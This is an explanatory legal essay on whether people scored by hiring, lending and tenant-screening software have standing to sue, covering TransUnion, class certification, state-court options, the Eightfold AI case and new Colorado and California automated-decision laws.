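Under *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), an association can also sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them would have standing, the suit relates to the association's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy requires members to take part individually. The last condition usually rules out damages, because each member would have to prove her own loss.

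A nurses' union could therefore seek an injunction against biased hiring software even if the union itself had lost nothing. But under *Summers*, the case about timber sales, it must identify a member who has been or will be harmed, and showing that the software has probably scored some of its 50,000 members is not enough. The Arizona Alliance for Retired Americans failed to meet this requirement because it had not identified a member whose current registration a county had canceled under the new law.

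That member is harder to find when the software is hidden, and she may not want future employers to know she is involved. In *Speech First v. Shrum* (2024), the federal appeals court in Denver let a group refer to its student members by pseudonyms. A group that uses a pseudonym still has to describe what happened to the member.

Justice Thomas would reconsider the doctrine of associational standing. In his separate opinion in the mifepristone case, he objected that an association with one injured member can seek relief for millions of uninjured members, and that the association itself has no injury for a court to remedy. No other justice joined the opinion, so *Hunt* is still the law.

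### Class actions with uninjured members

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs represent many people with similar claims. Once a judge certifies (approves) a class seeking damages, it normally includes everyone who fits the definition and doesn't opt out. It can therefore compensate people who never knew software had scored them, whereas Mobley's age collective covers only those who join. Class actions also make small claims worth pursuing. Few lawyers would spend years on a $1,000 claim, but 20,000 such claims are worth $20 million.

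The Court held in *TransUnion* that every class member must have standing to recover damages, but it did not say whether all of them must show standing before a class is certified. It agreed to decide a version of that question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, where blind patients had sued a laboratory company over check-in kiosks they couldn't use. Labcorp objected that the class included people who had never wanted to use the kiosks.

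On June 5, 2025, the justices dismissed the case on procedural grounds without answering the question, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Dismisses Cert Petition On Uninjured Class Members As Improvidently Granted* (2025). Kavanaugh dissented and would have held that a federal court can't certify a damages class that includes uninjured people, because sorting them from the injured would overwhelm the questions the members have in common.

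The appeals courts remain divided over whether to certify a class that includes uninjured members. Kroger's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to take up the question again, describes three approaches. Some courts refuse to certify a class with any uninjured members, some allow a very small number, and others allow many.

In Kroger's own case, customers want $200 in statutory damages for each 10-cent deposit that its Fred Meyer stores in Oregon charged on orange juice cartons that didn't require one. The company says it had already refunded at least 1,275 deposits, or 11.6% of the total. Those refunds came to $127.50, but statutory damages for the same deposits could come to $255,000. The Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld the class in May, holding that one named plaintiff with standing is enough at certification.

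The same court is stricter later in a case. The Ninth Circuit's *Healy v. Milliman, Inc* (2026) involved a company that sold life insurers reports that flagged applicants' medical risks. Husch Blackwell's *Ninth Circuit Looks to TransUnion v. Ramirez in FCRA Case* (2026) puts the class at more than 300,000 people. The court held that once a judge has certified a damages class, its unnamed members also need evidence of standing to survive summary judgment. That evidence can be circumstantial, so members don't each have to testify. Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Significant Decision Holding That Absent Class Members Must Demonstrate* notes that the court did not say what happens if only some members have such evidence.

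Suppose tenant-screening software wrongly lowered the scores of 10,000 applicants, but 2,000 of them still got the apartments they wanted on the usual terms. If those 2,000 have no injury, a court that allows only a few uninjured members would probably refuse to certify the class, while the Ninth Circuit could certify it and deal with the uninjured members later. Software may make it easier to separate injured from uninjured members than it was with the orange juice buyers, since Kroger gave refunds to some customers who had no receipts. A screening company's records may show which applicants' scores it sent to each landlord, and the landlord's records would show which applicants it rejected.

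The Supreme Court may yet decide the question in *The Kroger Co., dba Fred Meyer, Inc. v. Elisha Solano* (2026). The docket lists December 4, 2026, as the deadline for the customers' response.

### A defect that has not yet caused harm

Class certification doesn't help if the named plaintiffs have no injury themselves. In the Ninth Circuit's *Salhotra v. Simpson Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2026), homeowners who hoped to represent a class sued the maker of metal straps that help hold houses together, alleging that the straps corroded too soon. The judges found their claims of actual failures conclusory. That left a risk of future failure, which under *TransUnion* can't support a claim for damages. The homeowners also hadn't adequately alleged that they overpaid for the product, or that the straps would fail soon enough to justify an injunction.

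*Salhotra* applied *TransUnion* to a common kind of class action, in which everyone has the same defective product but few can show that it has failed. A class of people whose files contain the same software error would face the same objection if the error had not yet affected a decision about any named plaintiff. However, *Salhotra* is not binding precedent, and it did not address classes that mix injured and uninjured people.

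The court also upheld sanctions against the plaintiffs' lawyers, partly because an early complaint did not specify which products were in the homes or when they were installed. Judge Gabriel Sanchez dissented on the sanctions, reasoning that vague allegations may justify dismissing a complaint but don't make it baseless. Lawyers suing over hidden software should be able to distinguish the case, since job applicants can't inspect an employer's computers the way homeowners can inspect their own houses. They would still be wise to record how they tried to find out which product the employer used.

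### States

A state can sue to protect its residents' general well-being, under a doctrine called *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico accused Virginia apple growers of illegally favoring foreign workers over Puerto Ricans. Although the case involved fewer than 800 temporary jobs and Puerto Rico had about three million people, the Supreme Court let it sue because discrimination against some of its residents could harm the rest. A state must have an interest of its own and can't sue just to collect a debt for a particular resident. A state also generally can't use this doctrine against the federal government, as the Court repeated in *Haaland v. Brackeen*.

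By the same reasoning, a state could argue that software that wrongly rejects thousands of its residents for apartments harms the state's housing market and its interest in preventing discrimination. The state would not have to identify every rejected applicant at the start of the suit.

More often, an attorney general enforces the state's own consumer protection or civil rights law, usually in state court, where Article III doesn't apply. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Campbell alleged that Earnest's AI lending model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company failed to test its models for such effects. Because the case settled, no court ruled on those allegations.

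A borrower whom Earnest turned down would have struggled to discover this pattern. An attorney general can often demand a company's records before filing suit, which largely solves the detection problem that fair housing groups face.

Congress has also authorized states to sue for their residents under some federal laws, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a state could use that power in federal court to collect damages for people like the 6,332 in *TransUnion*, who could not themselves recover for their false alerts. The state could argue that it is doing a government's job by enforcing the law for the public. The company could reply that the money would still go to people with no injury.

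Residents can't force an attorney general to bring any of these cases. An office with a few dozen consumer lawyers has to choose among scams, data breaches and biased software, and a new attorney general may drop a predecessor's investigation.

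## What legislatures and state courts can change

Legislatures can let affected people sue, rather than relying only on attorneys general. A federal law of this kind would get only some of those people into federal court, because the others would still lack a concrete injury. State legislatures have more freedom because Article III does not bind state courts, but some recent state AI laws leave enforcement to public officials.

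Suppose Congress required landlords to tell applicants whenever software scores them, and to let them see and correct the data before deciding on the application. Anyone who didn't get this notice could collect $1,000. Irene applies for an apartment, the landlord's software scores her, and nobody tells her. The statute gives her a legal claim, but whether she has standing depends mainly on what harm, if any, the missing notice caused her.

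### What Congress can and cannot do

In *Lujan*, Justice Scalia cited losing the benefits of living in a racially integrated community as an example of a real harm that Congress can let people sue over. People can suffer that loss even if no statute mentions it, and Congress only let them sue over it. Similarly, an applicant who loses an apartment because software matched her to someone else's eviction record has suffered a real harm, even if no older law gave her a claim.

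Congress can also give people a right to information, as it did for the voters in *Akins*. In 1989, the Supreme Court observed that people who ask for records under the Freedom of Information Act need to show only that the government refused.

But Congress may not "enact an injury into existence". Justice Kavanaugh took that phrase in *TransUnion* from *Hagy v. Demers & Adams* (2018). In *Hagy*, a lender's lawyer wrote to confirm that the lender would not pursue a couple for the rest of their debt, but he left out a statement, required by federal law, that the letter came from a debt collector. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati found no standing because the letter was good news for the couple and the omission had done them no harm.

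Beske (2026), in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power*, gives a higher-stakes example. In 2003, to prevent identity theft, Congress barred shops from printing more than the last five digits of a customer's card number on a receipt, and let customers sue for up to $1,000. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court to consider the question has held that a customer with an illegal receipt has no standing if nobody has misused the number.

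Congress could improve Irene's chances by stating in the statute that renters lose homes because of mistakes they could have corrected if their scores hadn't been hidden. That would supply the link between injury and plaintiff that Justice Kennedy asked for in *Lujan*, but a finding about renters in general doesn't establish what happened to Irene.

### When missing information is an injury

The plaintiffs in *TransUnion* also complained that the company told them about the terrorist alerts in a separate letter, without a summary of their rights. The federal government supported them on this point, arguing that they had suffered an informational injury like the one in *Akins*.

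Kavanaugh replied that the plaintiffs had received the information, but in the wrong format. He added that they had identified no "downstream consequences" and that an informational injury with no adverse effects is not enough for standing. Lower courts disagree about how broadly that second point applies. It could apply mainly to badly formatted disclosures, or it could require everyone who is refused information to show how the refusal affected them. Bloomberg Law's *Will Public Information Suits Clean Up Standing Mess?* (2026) describes continuing confusion even in suits over public records, and notes that in March 2026 the Supreme Court passed up a chance to clarify the matter.

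In *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia required plaintiffs who were denied information to show some consequence, but was fairly generous about what counted. Renters had asked a tenant-screening company for their files after it reported criminal records that weren't theirs. The company did not tell them where it had gotten the records. The court held that they had standing because the omission made it harder to correct the mistakes, which was the kind of harm Congress had wanted to prevent.

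Irene would have a good case for standing on similar facts. If the software counted another woman's eviction and the landlord rejected Irene because of it, the missing notice deprived her of a chance to correct the record.

Irene's case would be harder if the eviction were her own. In 2018, two appeals courts reached different results in cases where employers had allegedly failed to give applicants a proper chance to respond to background reports. In *Robertson v. Allied Solutions*, the Seventh Circuit let a woman sue although she did not say her report was wrong, because she had lost the chance to explain it. In *Dutta v. State Farm*, the Ninth Circuit held that a man had no standing because the debt on his credit report would have disqualified him whatever he said. The facts explain part of the difference, since an employer who is willing to listen may be persuaded. By that reasoning, it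 would matter whether Irene's landlord makes exceptions for old evictions.

A renter probably has no standing in federal court if the landlord accepted her on the usual terms. She might establish standing by showing that she would have applied to another building rather than let a program score her, but she would need evidence that she cares more about being scored by a program than most renters do.

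It is also hard to tell how the missing notice affected Irene, because she can't say what she would have corrected until she sees the data. She may be able to request her file before suing if an outside screening company supplied the score, but if the landlord ran its own software, she may have nothing to request.

### The case for letting Irene sue anyway

The theories of standing differ most on the case in which Irene got the apartment. She can't identify anything she lost, but the landlord broke a law that Congress wrote to protect people like her.

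The *TransUnion* majority would deny her standing. Its best argument is that such suits could become very large without any elected official having decided that the violation was worth punishing. If a national landlord forgot the notice for 300,000 applicants and accepted all of them, they could together claim $300 million for an omission that hurt nobody. Kavanaugh expressed the same worry with his example of a universal right to clean air.

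Justice Thomas, writing for all four dissenters in *TransUnion*, would let Irene sue. As in his *Spokeo* opinion, he asked to whom the defendant owed the duty. The landlord owed Irene a notice about her own application, so breaking that duty injured her, much as trespassing wrongs a landowner even if it does no damage. She would need to show more if the statute only required landlords to publish a general description of their software, because they would owe that duty to everyone.

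Thomas could point to *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), decided three months earlier. Campus police had stopped a student from handing out religious literature, and the college later dropped the policy, leaving him with only a claim for nominal damages, a token sum for the violation of a right. The Court held 8–1 that he could continue his suit, in an opinion by Thomas that Kavanaugh joined. Beske finds it hard to see why a violated right was enough in March and not in June. The majority's defenders can answer that the police had actually silenced the student, whereas an applicant with a missing notice may have been unaware of any problem.

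In a separate opinion, Justice Kagan agreed with Thomas about the result and accused the majority of turning standing "from a doctrine of judicial modesty into a tool of judicial aggrandizement". She would keep the requirement of a concrete injury but let Congress decide what meets it, unless Congress could not reasonably have thought the suit would help compensate for or prevent a harm. Irene would pass this test easily, because a landlord that has to pay for missing notices will probably send them, and some recipients will catch mistakes. A claim under a statute that awarded $1,000 for a notice in the wrong typeface might not pass.

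A few weeks before *TransUnion*, Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, proposed a different limit. In *Sierra v. City of Hallandale Beach* (2021), a deaf man sued a Florida city because its online videos had no captions. Newsom agreed that he could sue, but argued that the injury-in-fact test has little basis in Article III. He read Article III to mean that a plaintiff has a "case" if the law gives him a legal right to sue (a cause of action). In his view, the limit on Congress comes from Article II, which gives executive power to the President, so Congress can't authorize private people to sue for wrongs done to society in general or for remedies that go to the public at large.

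On Newsom's theory, Irene could sue for her own $1,000. She could not sue to make the landlord pay a fine to the Treasury, because collecting fines for the public is the government's job. The theory directly addresses the majority's worry about executive power, without asking judges to decide whether Irene was harmed. But it depends heavily on who receives the money, and 300,000 applicants collecting $1,000 each would look a lot like a prosecution, even if they kept the money.

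### Scholars who reject the test

William Fletcher, a law professor who later became a Ninth Circuit judge, reached a similar conclusion about causes of action in a 1988 article, *The Structure of Standing*. He thought that someone who sincerely feels injured is injured, so a judge who denies it is really deciding that the law shouldn't protect her. He would ask instead whether the statute entitles the plaintiff to enforce the duty. Irene's statute settles that question, because it lets anyone who didn't get the notice collect.

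In an article that Beske quotes, Cass Sunstein makes a related argument about the majority's use of history, comparing *TransUnion* to *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. In both cases, he argues, the Court treated the old common law as a neutral starting point and used it to defeat the choices of elected lawmakers. Automated tenant scores did not exist in the eighteenth century, so a search for historical counterparts puts Irene at a disadvantage. The comparison to *Lochner* is somewhat unfair, because *TransUnion* left the statute in force and officials can still enforce it. But Sunstein's objection to the starting point is a good one, and Newsom later observed that the privacy torts on Kavanaugh's list date from the late nineteenth century at the earliest.

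In *Privacy Harms*, privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue that courts overlook many kinds of harm. One is the failure to tell people how others use their data, because it takes away their ability to make choices about it. On this view, Irene was harmed even though she got the apartment. Citron and Solove also argue that courts shouldn't require harm when a lawsuit is meant to deter violations rather than compensate someone.

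Beske concentrates on prevention. A notice lets applicants find mistakes before they lose anything, so a court that waits for somebody to lose a home defeats the statute's purpose. She argues that deciding which risks are intolerable is Congress's job, and that federal regulators would struggle to learn about violations that leave so little trace. Violations involving hidden scores would be even harder to detect than her own example, an illegal receipt, which the customer can at least read.

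Congress can address the reasonable worry about enormous awards more directly, by capping damages. The Truth in Lending Act already limits the statutory damages that a class can recover from a lender to $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. With a similar cap, the damages would be manageable for the landlord, and Irene's suit would still give it a reason to send the notices.

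Jonathan Siegel, another law professor, has suggested that Congress could get around *TransUnion* by letting people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, an old arrangement called *qui tam*. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that such plaintiffs have standing, because the government has in effect assigned them part of its claim. Irene could then sue over the landlord's violation without an injury of her own. Courts might find *qui tam* unconstitutional, though. Thomas, who would have let Irene sue in her own name, wrote in 2023 that there are substantial arguments that *qui tam* suits violate Article II.

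### State courts can hear what federal courts can't

Thomas warned in a footnote that *TransUnion* might be a "pyrrhic victory" for the company. He pointed out that Congress can still give uninjured consumers a right to sue, so the decision may leave state courts as the only place to use that right.

The principle comes from *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). Taxpayers and a teachers' association had challenged Arizona's mineral leases in the state's own courts, arguing that the leases violated federal law. They won there, although the US Supreme Court thought they would have lacked standing in a federal trial court. The justices explained that the limits of Article III don't apply to state courts, even when those courts are interpreting federal law. (The mining companies could then appeal to the Supreme Court, because losing had injured them.)

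In June 2026, the California Court of Appeal held in *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc.* that a violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act is enough to sue in California, even if the plaintiff suffered no loss. Terry Askins had applied for a trucking job at CRST, which ran background checks on him. He alleged that the company mixed its disclosure about the checks with other material, although the Act requires a separate document. The forms confused him, but he had no other harm to show. The court ruled for him, noting that the Act offers a choice between "actual damages" and statutory damages, which would make little sense if everyone had to prove a loss.

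Another division of the same court had held the opposite in 2022 (Fliegel and Simons, 2026, *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement*). An applicant's chances in California may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

California's legislature can decide for each kind of claim whether plaintiffs must show an injury. In January 2026, the state's Court of Appeal held in *Yeh v. Barrington Pacific* that people can sue without an actual injury under a state law on background reports, which provides a minimum recovery of $10,000. Maatman, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *No Actual Harm Required* that the same plaintiffs lost their claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, because that law requires a loss of money or property.

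Other states are stricter. Beske lists courts in Florida, Indiana and Missouri that have borrowed federal standing rules, and thinks more states are moving toward those rules than resisting them. In November 2025, the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Fausett v. Walgreen Co.* that a customer couldn't sue over a receipt that showed too many digits of her card number, because the risk of identity theft was speculative. The court relied on Illinois's own standing doctrine, so *ASARCO* did not help her. If Irene rented in Illinois, she might lose in both court systems.

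### Moving a case to federal court, and back

A company sued in state court can usually move ("remove") the case to federal court if the plaintiff's claim is based on federal law, or if the case is a large class action involving people from different states. The company must then show that the plaintiff has standing. If it appears at any point before final judgment that she doesn't, the judge must normally send the case back to state court.

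As in the suits over chatbots' false statements, the company would therefore gain little by arguing that Irene wasn't hurt. In 2023, a federal judge in North Carolina sent a case about receipts back to state court because the plaintiff had no concrete injury.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets any "aggrieved" person collect $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumb for a season pass without the written consent that the law requires. The Illinois Supreme Court let his mother sue on his behalf although he had suffered no further harm. *Fausett* did not overrule that decision. The Illinois legislature wrote the biometric statute to protect aggrieved people, whereas the receipt law in *Fausett* is federal.

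Companies have often moved these suits to federal court, which sometimes reverses the parties' usual positions on standing. In *Bryant*, the Seventh Circuit case about a vending machine that took fingerprints, the company argued that the worker had standing, and she argued that she did not. The court agreed with the company about her claim that it had taken her fingerprint without informed consent. But she also complained that the company had not published a schedule for deleting the data. The court held that the company owed that duty to the public, so she lacked standing for that claim in federal court and it was left for state court. The judges drew on Justice Thomas's distinction between private and public rights in *Spokeo*.

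In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), Facebook argued that Illinois users had suffered no concrete injury when it used face recognition on their photos. The Ninth Circuit held that creating a template of a person's face without consent invades their privacy, and Facebook later settled for $650 million. A company whose software only scores a form that an applicant filled in has a better argument that it caused no concrete injury, since it has not measured anyone's body.

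The District of Columbia's local courts are another option. Congress created them under Article I of the Constitution, so Article III doesn't bind them, though they usually follow its standing rules by choice. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021), the District's highest court held that the local consumer protection statute lets public interest organizations sue without meeting those rules. Such a statute could help advocacy groups that lost access to federal court after the 2024 mifepristone decision.

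RentGrow faces a suit under that District statute. It had defeated Marco Fernandez's federal claim because nobody had understood the false match on his report. MLex's *In US tenant algorithm suits, progress in DC court* reported that the District case would go forward in 2026 and contrasted it with the uncertainty in federal court. The plaintiffs still have to prove that RentGrow's screening services broke the consumer law.

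### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

A pending case over hiring software raises almost all of these issues. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik applied for jobs at companies that use Eightfold AI and never got an interview. According to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that Eightfold gathered data about applicants from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, scored each applicant from zero to five, and filtered out low scorers before any human looked at them. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that the company also allegedly labeled people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

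Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, so applicants had a right to know about them and dispute mistakes. They don't claim that the scores were biased. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft and Chevron among Eightfold's customers. Eightfold denies being a consumer reporting agency and says the plaintiffs have misrepresented both its product and the law.

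The plaintiffs filed *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* in California state court in Contra Costa County in January 2026. They sued under the federal credit reporting statute, the California background-report law from *Yeh*, and the Unfair Competition Law. MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026) reported that Eightfold had moved the case to federal court by March.

If Kistler and Bhaumik had started in federal court, Eightfold could have cited *Dutta* and argued that a chance to dispute the scores wouldn't have gotten them the jobs. That argument is much less useful now because, if it succeeded, the claims would go back to a county where trial judges would probably follow *Askins*. The state background-report law sets minimum damages of $10,000 per person, or $50 million for a class of 5,000 applicants.

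The plaintiffs can also argue that they have standing. Employers allegedly received and used the scores, unlike the 6,332 alerts in *TransUnion* that stayed in the company's files, and the plaintiffs lost a chance at a job. But they don't know whether the data behind their scores was wrong, because the reports were hidden. A judge could also divide the case, as in *Bryant*, keeping the claims that involve a concrete injury and sending the rest back to state court.

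### Who can enforce the new state laws

None of this helps someone whose legislature has given her no right to sue. Colorado's new law on automated decisions resembles Irene's statute in some ways. The law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, replaces an earlier AI act that never took effect. It will require companies to tell people when software has materially influenced an important decision about them. Someone who gets an unfavorable decision will be able to correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider.

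But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and individuals can't sue under it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. If Irene lived in Colorado and a landlord failed to notify her, she couldn't sue under this law in state or federal court, however badly the omission had hurt her. She could still sue under existing discrimination law if she had evidence of discrimination. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* also set out how to divide fault in such a suit between a system's developer and the company that used it.

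The attorney general might not pursue many isolated mistakes. His office has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies get used to the law. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asked for a longer period to comply. Irene has the opposite problem, since a landlord that simply forgot to give her the notice would be a low priority.

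The Colorado law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*), but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still expected that date (*A view from DC*, 2026). California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect the same day. California's privacy statute lets individuals sue over certain data breaches but leaves enforcement of its other rules, including these regulations, to state officials.

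California's legislature considered letting workers sue over automated firing but dropped the idea. Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone. An employer that fires a worker mainly because of a program's output must tell the worker so in writing. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft describes a provision that let workers sue for damages. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Workers might still try to use an older California statute that lets employees sue for many labor law penalties on the state's behalf. The new rules apply from July 2027.

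California's law on companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner, lets people sue. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes its safeguards for children, such as a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. But the legislature limited the right to sue to people who have suffered an "injury in fact", a phrase from federal standing law. To let Irene sue after getting her apartment, a state would have to give her a private claim without that requirement.

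Legislators have reasons to hesitate. After courts interpreted the Illinois biometric law to allow separate damages for every scan, potential awards became enormous, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company. People can still sue, but the risk of ruinous awards is lower. Congress could also override state laws, although Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) says the draft of the most comprehensive federal AI bill would leave state rules on AI in employment in place.
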